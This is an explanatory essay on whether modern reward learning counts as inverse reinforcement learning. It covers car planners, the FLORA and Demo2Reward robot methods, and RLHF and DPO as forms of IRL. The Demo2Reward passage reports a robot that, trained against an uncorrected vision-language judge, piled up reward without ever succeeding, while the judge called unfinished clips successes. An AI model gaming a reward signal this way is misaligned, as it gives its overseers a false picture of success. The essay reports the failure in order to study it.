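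The largest developers publish little about how their cars plan, so their methods are harder to determine. In 2024 Tesla described its driving software as a single neural network trained on millions of video clips, which sounds closer to behavioural cloning than to IRL. Waymo's researchers have combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using a simple hand-written reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but the company's cars don't necessarily use the published method. Neither company is known to have said that its cars get their objectives by IRL.

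### Rewards from a few demonstrations

Robot researchers have a different reason to return to demonstrations. A person can record five in a few minutes, and a pretrained model may be able to supply the general knowledge that five examples lack.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, wanted a reward that would still work after somebody moved the camera or swapped one box for another. Their system, FLORA, learns from five demonstrations:

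1. Software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target through each video, and ignores the rest of the image.
2. A language model writes a short program that turns these tracks into a measure of progress.
3. A numerical search tunes the thresholds and weights in the program to suit the demonstrations.
4. The language model revises the program in the light of the results, and the search runs again.

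Xu and colleagues used the resulting rewards to train a real arm to insert a peg, open a box and unscrew a light bulb. They report that the same rewards worked without retraining for new positions, camera angles and objects. They avoided ordinary IRL because it often needs features chosen in advance, strong assumptions or a large number of demonstrations.

FLORA resembles IRL but learns a different part of the reward. It uses progress as the potential in reward shaping, on top of a separate signal for whether the task has succeeded. That signal already defines the objective, so FLORA learns only guidance towards it. IRL can never determine this part of a reward from behaviour.

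*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to correct a vision-language model (VLM) that judges whether a robot has succeeded. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up a can and put it in the right place. Given the standard instruction, the VLM reported success in 26.1% of the clips in which the robot had not finished, often when the robot had only picked up the can. In another task, a robot that practised with an uncorrected VLM as its judge collected more and more reward without ever succeeding.

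Their method, Demo2Reward, changes only the wording of the instruction. A person marks the point of success in a few demonstrations, usually three. A second VLM looks at the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the system keeps if it improves this score:

score = share of unfinished clips judged unfinished + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged finished

After 100 proposals, the judge no longer reported any false successes on the can demonstrations, but it recognised only 68.8% of the real ones, down from 100%. The formula favours this trade-off because it weights false successes a hundred times as heavily as missed ones. An instruction that made the judge answer "failure" every time would score 1.00, and the one the system found scores only about 1.007. Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times because it tends to get stuck on instructions that always produce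 "failure". Some of the successful wordings are odd, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM saw it as red.

They also trained a real arm to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations to tune the judge. The arm succeeded about as often as one trained with a hand-written success test. Gumbsch and colleagues distinguish their method from IRL because it does not try to recover a reward from scratch. The new instruction has to agree with a person's labels but does not have to explain why the demonstrator moved as she did.

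### What the surviving uses share

Google and the car developers get their demonstrations almost free, because people drive anyway. They also have good models of the task, since a road map shows where each turn leads and software can predict fairly well where a car will be in three seconds. Both already had planners that lacked only a good way to compare the options. Hardly any of this is true of housework. Developers have to pay people to fold laundry with robot arms, and the movement of a crumpled shirt is much harder to predict than that of a car.

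FLORA and Demo2Reward have to generalise from a few examples, without a good model of the task. They rely on a language model or VLM for the knowledge that earlier researchers put into feature lists.

### The case for a broad definition

Companies that train chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model is fitted to their choices. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a Markov decision process whose reward is missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the transition adds it to the text. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so the reward has to come from data about people. They conclude that RLHF "can be viewed as" IRL. They extend this view to direct preference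 optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to people's choices without training a separate reward model.

The mathematics supports those who count the newer methods as IRL. Picking the better of two answers is an action, and the standard formula for comparisons is the maximum entropy formula with two paths instead of millions. Fitting a reward to comparisons is therefore an IRL problem in which the task lasts one step. It seems arbitrary to say that a driver reveals her reward by picking one of several routes but that someone picking one of two answers does not.

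The broad definition also fits the original motivation for IRL, which was to handle goals that people can recognise but can't specify. RLHF does this commercially on a huge scale. Russell's 2016 remarks allowed for interaction as well as observation, and asking someone to choose is a form of interaction. The progress models that score robot videos learn from demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did. On this view, the forecasters were right that machines would infer rewards from human behaviour, and were wrong only about which behaviour would be most useful.

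Malomgré and Simoens (2026) use the name even more loosely in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They propose learning a score directly from expert data, with high values for situations like those in the data, and call this IRL although it involves no search for a policy.

### The meaning the forecasts used

Malomgré and Simoens also give the traditional definition, which is much narrower:

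max over R of [ min over π of ( E_expert[R] − E_π[R] ) ]

Here E_expert[R] is the reward that the expert earns on average and E_π[R] is what a policy π earns. For each candidate reward R, the algorithm finds the policy that does best against the expert, and it keeps the reward that leaves the expert furthest ahead, or least far behind. Abbeel and Ng's loop has the same form. In words, the early papers describe a method with four parts:

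- The evidence is a person doing the task.
- The algorithm assumes that her actions pursue a reward, perfectly or with some errors.
- It solves for a reward that explains those actions.
- The robot uses that reward to work out its own behaviour.

Sun and van der Schaar keep part of this distinction themselves. Their table of problem settings lists IRL, which learns from behaviour, separately from preference-based reinforcement learning, which includes RLHF and DPO.

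Schwarzer and colleagues show that a method can depart from the narrow definition even when it learns from ordinary behaviour. They treat what a person does as an indication of her goal rather than an attempt to achieve it. For example, someone who points at a shelf tells the robot where the mug should go, but pointing doesn't move the mug. An algorithm that looked for the reward her arm movements maximise would infer that her goal was to point.

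### Three borderline cases

The table compares three newer methods with the four parts of the narrow definition.

| Method | Evidence is a person doing the task | Assumes that her behaviour pursues the reward | Solves for a reward that explains it | Machine then pursues the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | No, she judges finished attempts | Yes, in her choices | Yes | Yes |
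| Progress models | Often | Only that she gets nearer the goal | No | Sometimes |
| Pretraining on human text | Rarely | No | No | No |

Of the newer methods, preference comparisons come closest to inverse reinforcement learning. They are easier to give than demonstrations, but they reveal only what somebody thought to ask about. A person demonstrating how to carry a full cup across a room shows how she balances speed against spills, even if nobody asks.

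Progress models use demonstrations but discard much of the information IRL would extract from them. Suppose the person carrying the cup walks round a pale rug. An IRL algorithm would have to find a reward function that accounts for the detour, and it might infer that spilling coffee on the rug is worse than losing a few seconds. A progress model doesn't have to account for the detour, and it may well give the highest score to a robot that crosses the rug and arrives. Schwarzer and colleagues also distinguish such methods from their own, because the labels in those methods come from frame order or annotations.

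Pretraining has the weakest claim to being a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Writing is human behaviour, but writing about cooking is not a demonstration of cooking, and the model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Sun and van der Schaar class this as behavioural cloning. A model trained on thousands of novels probably learns to infer what the characters want, since that helps to predict what they will do. But pretraining doesn't produce a reward function. One appears only later, when somebody asks the model to write reward code or judge a video.

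### How the definition changes the scores

It seems fairest to judge each forecast by what its author meant by inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng meant learning from demonstrations of the task. Russell's later statements were looser, and a broad definition fits some of them better.

The second claim was that robots would get their objectives by inference from demonstrations, mainly through IRL. Under the narrow definition, this is true of some car planners but of none of the leading general-purpose robots whose training is public. Google Maps is a success for IRL, but it is not a robot. If the definition includes learning from preference comparisons, chatbots count too, but they aren't robots either and don't learn their rewards from demonstrations. If it also includes progress models and people's judgments of success, such as those used to train π\*0.6, IRL has a supporting role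 in some robot systems, most of which still learned to act mainly by copying. IRL is the main route only if behavioural cloning counts as well, and the claim could then hardly fail, because the definition would include the method the forecasters were arguing against.

The fourth claim, that books, films and the web would supply the evidence about what people value, could be right even if no one used IRL. The definition of IRL therefore affects whether IRL gets the credit more than whether the claim is right. Under the narrow meaning, a machine would have to solve for the rewards that explain people's actions from accounts of what they did, and no robot system in the published record appears to do this. Under the broadest meaning, pretraining counts, and a VLM that judges a robot's work is applying values inferred from text and images. That would be close to the IRL from text and video that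 Open Philanthropy mentioned in 2016.
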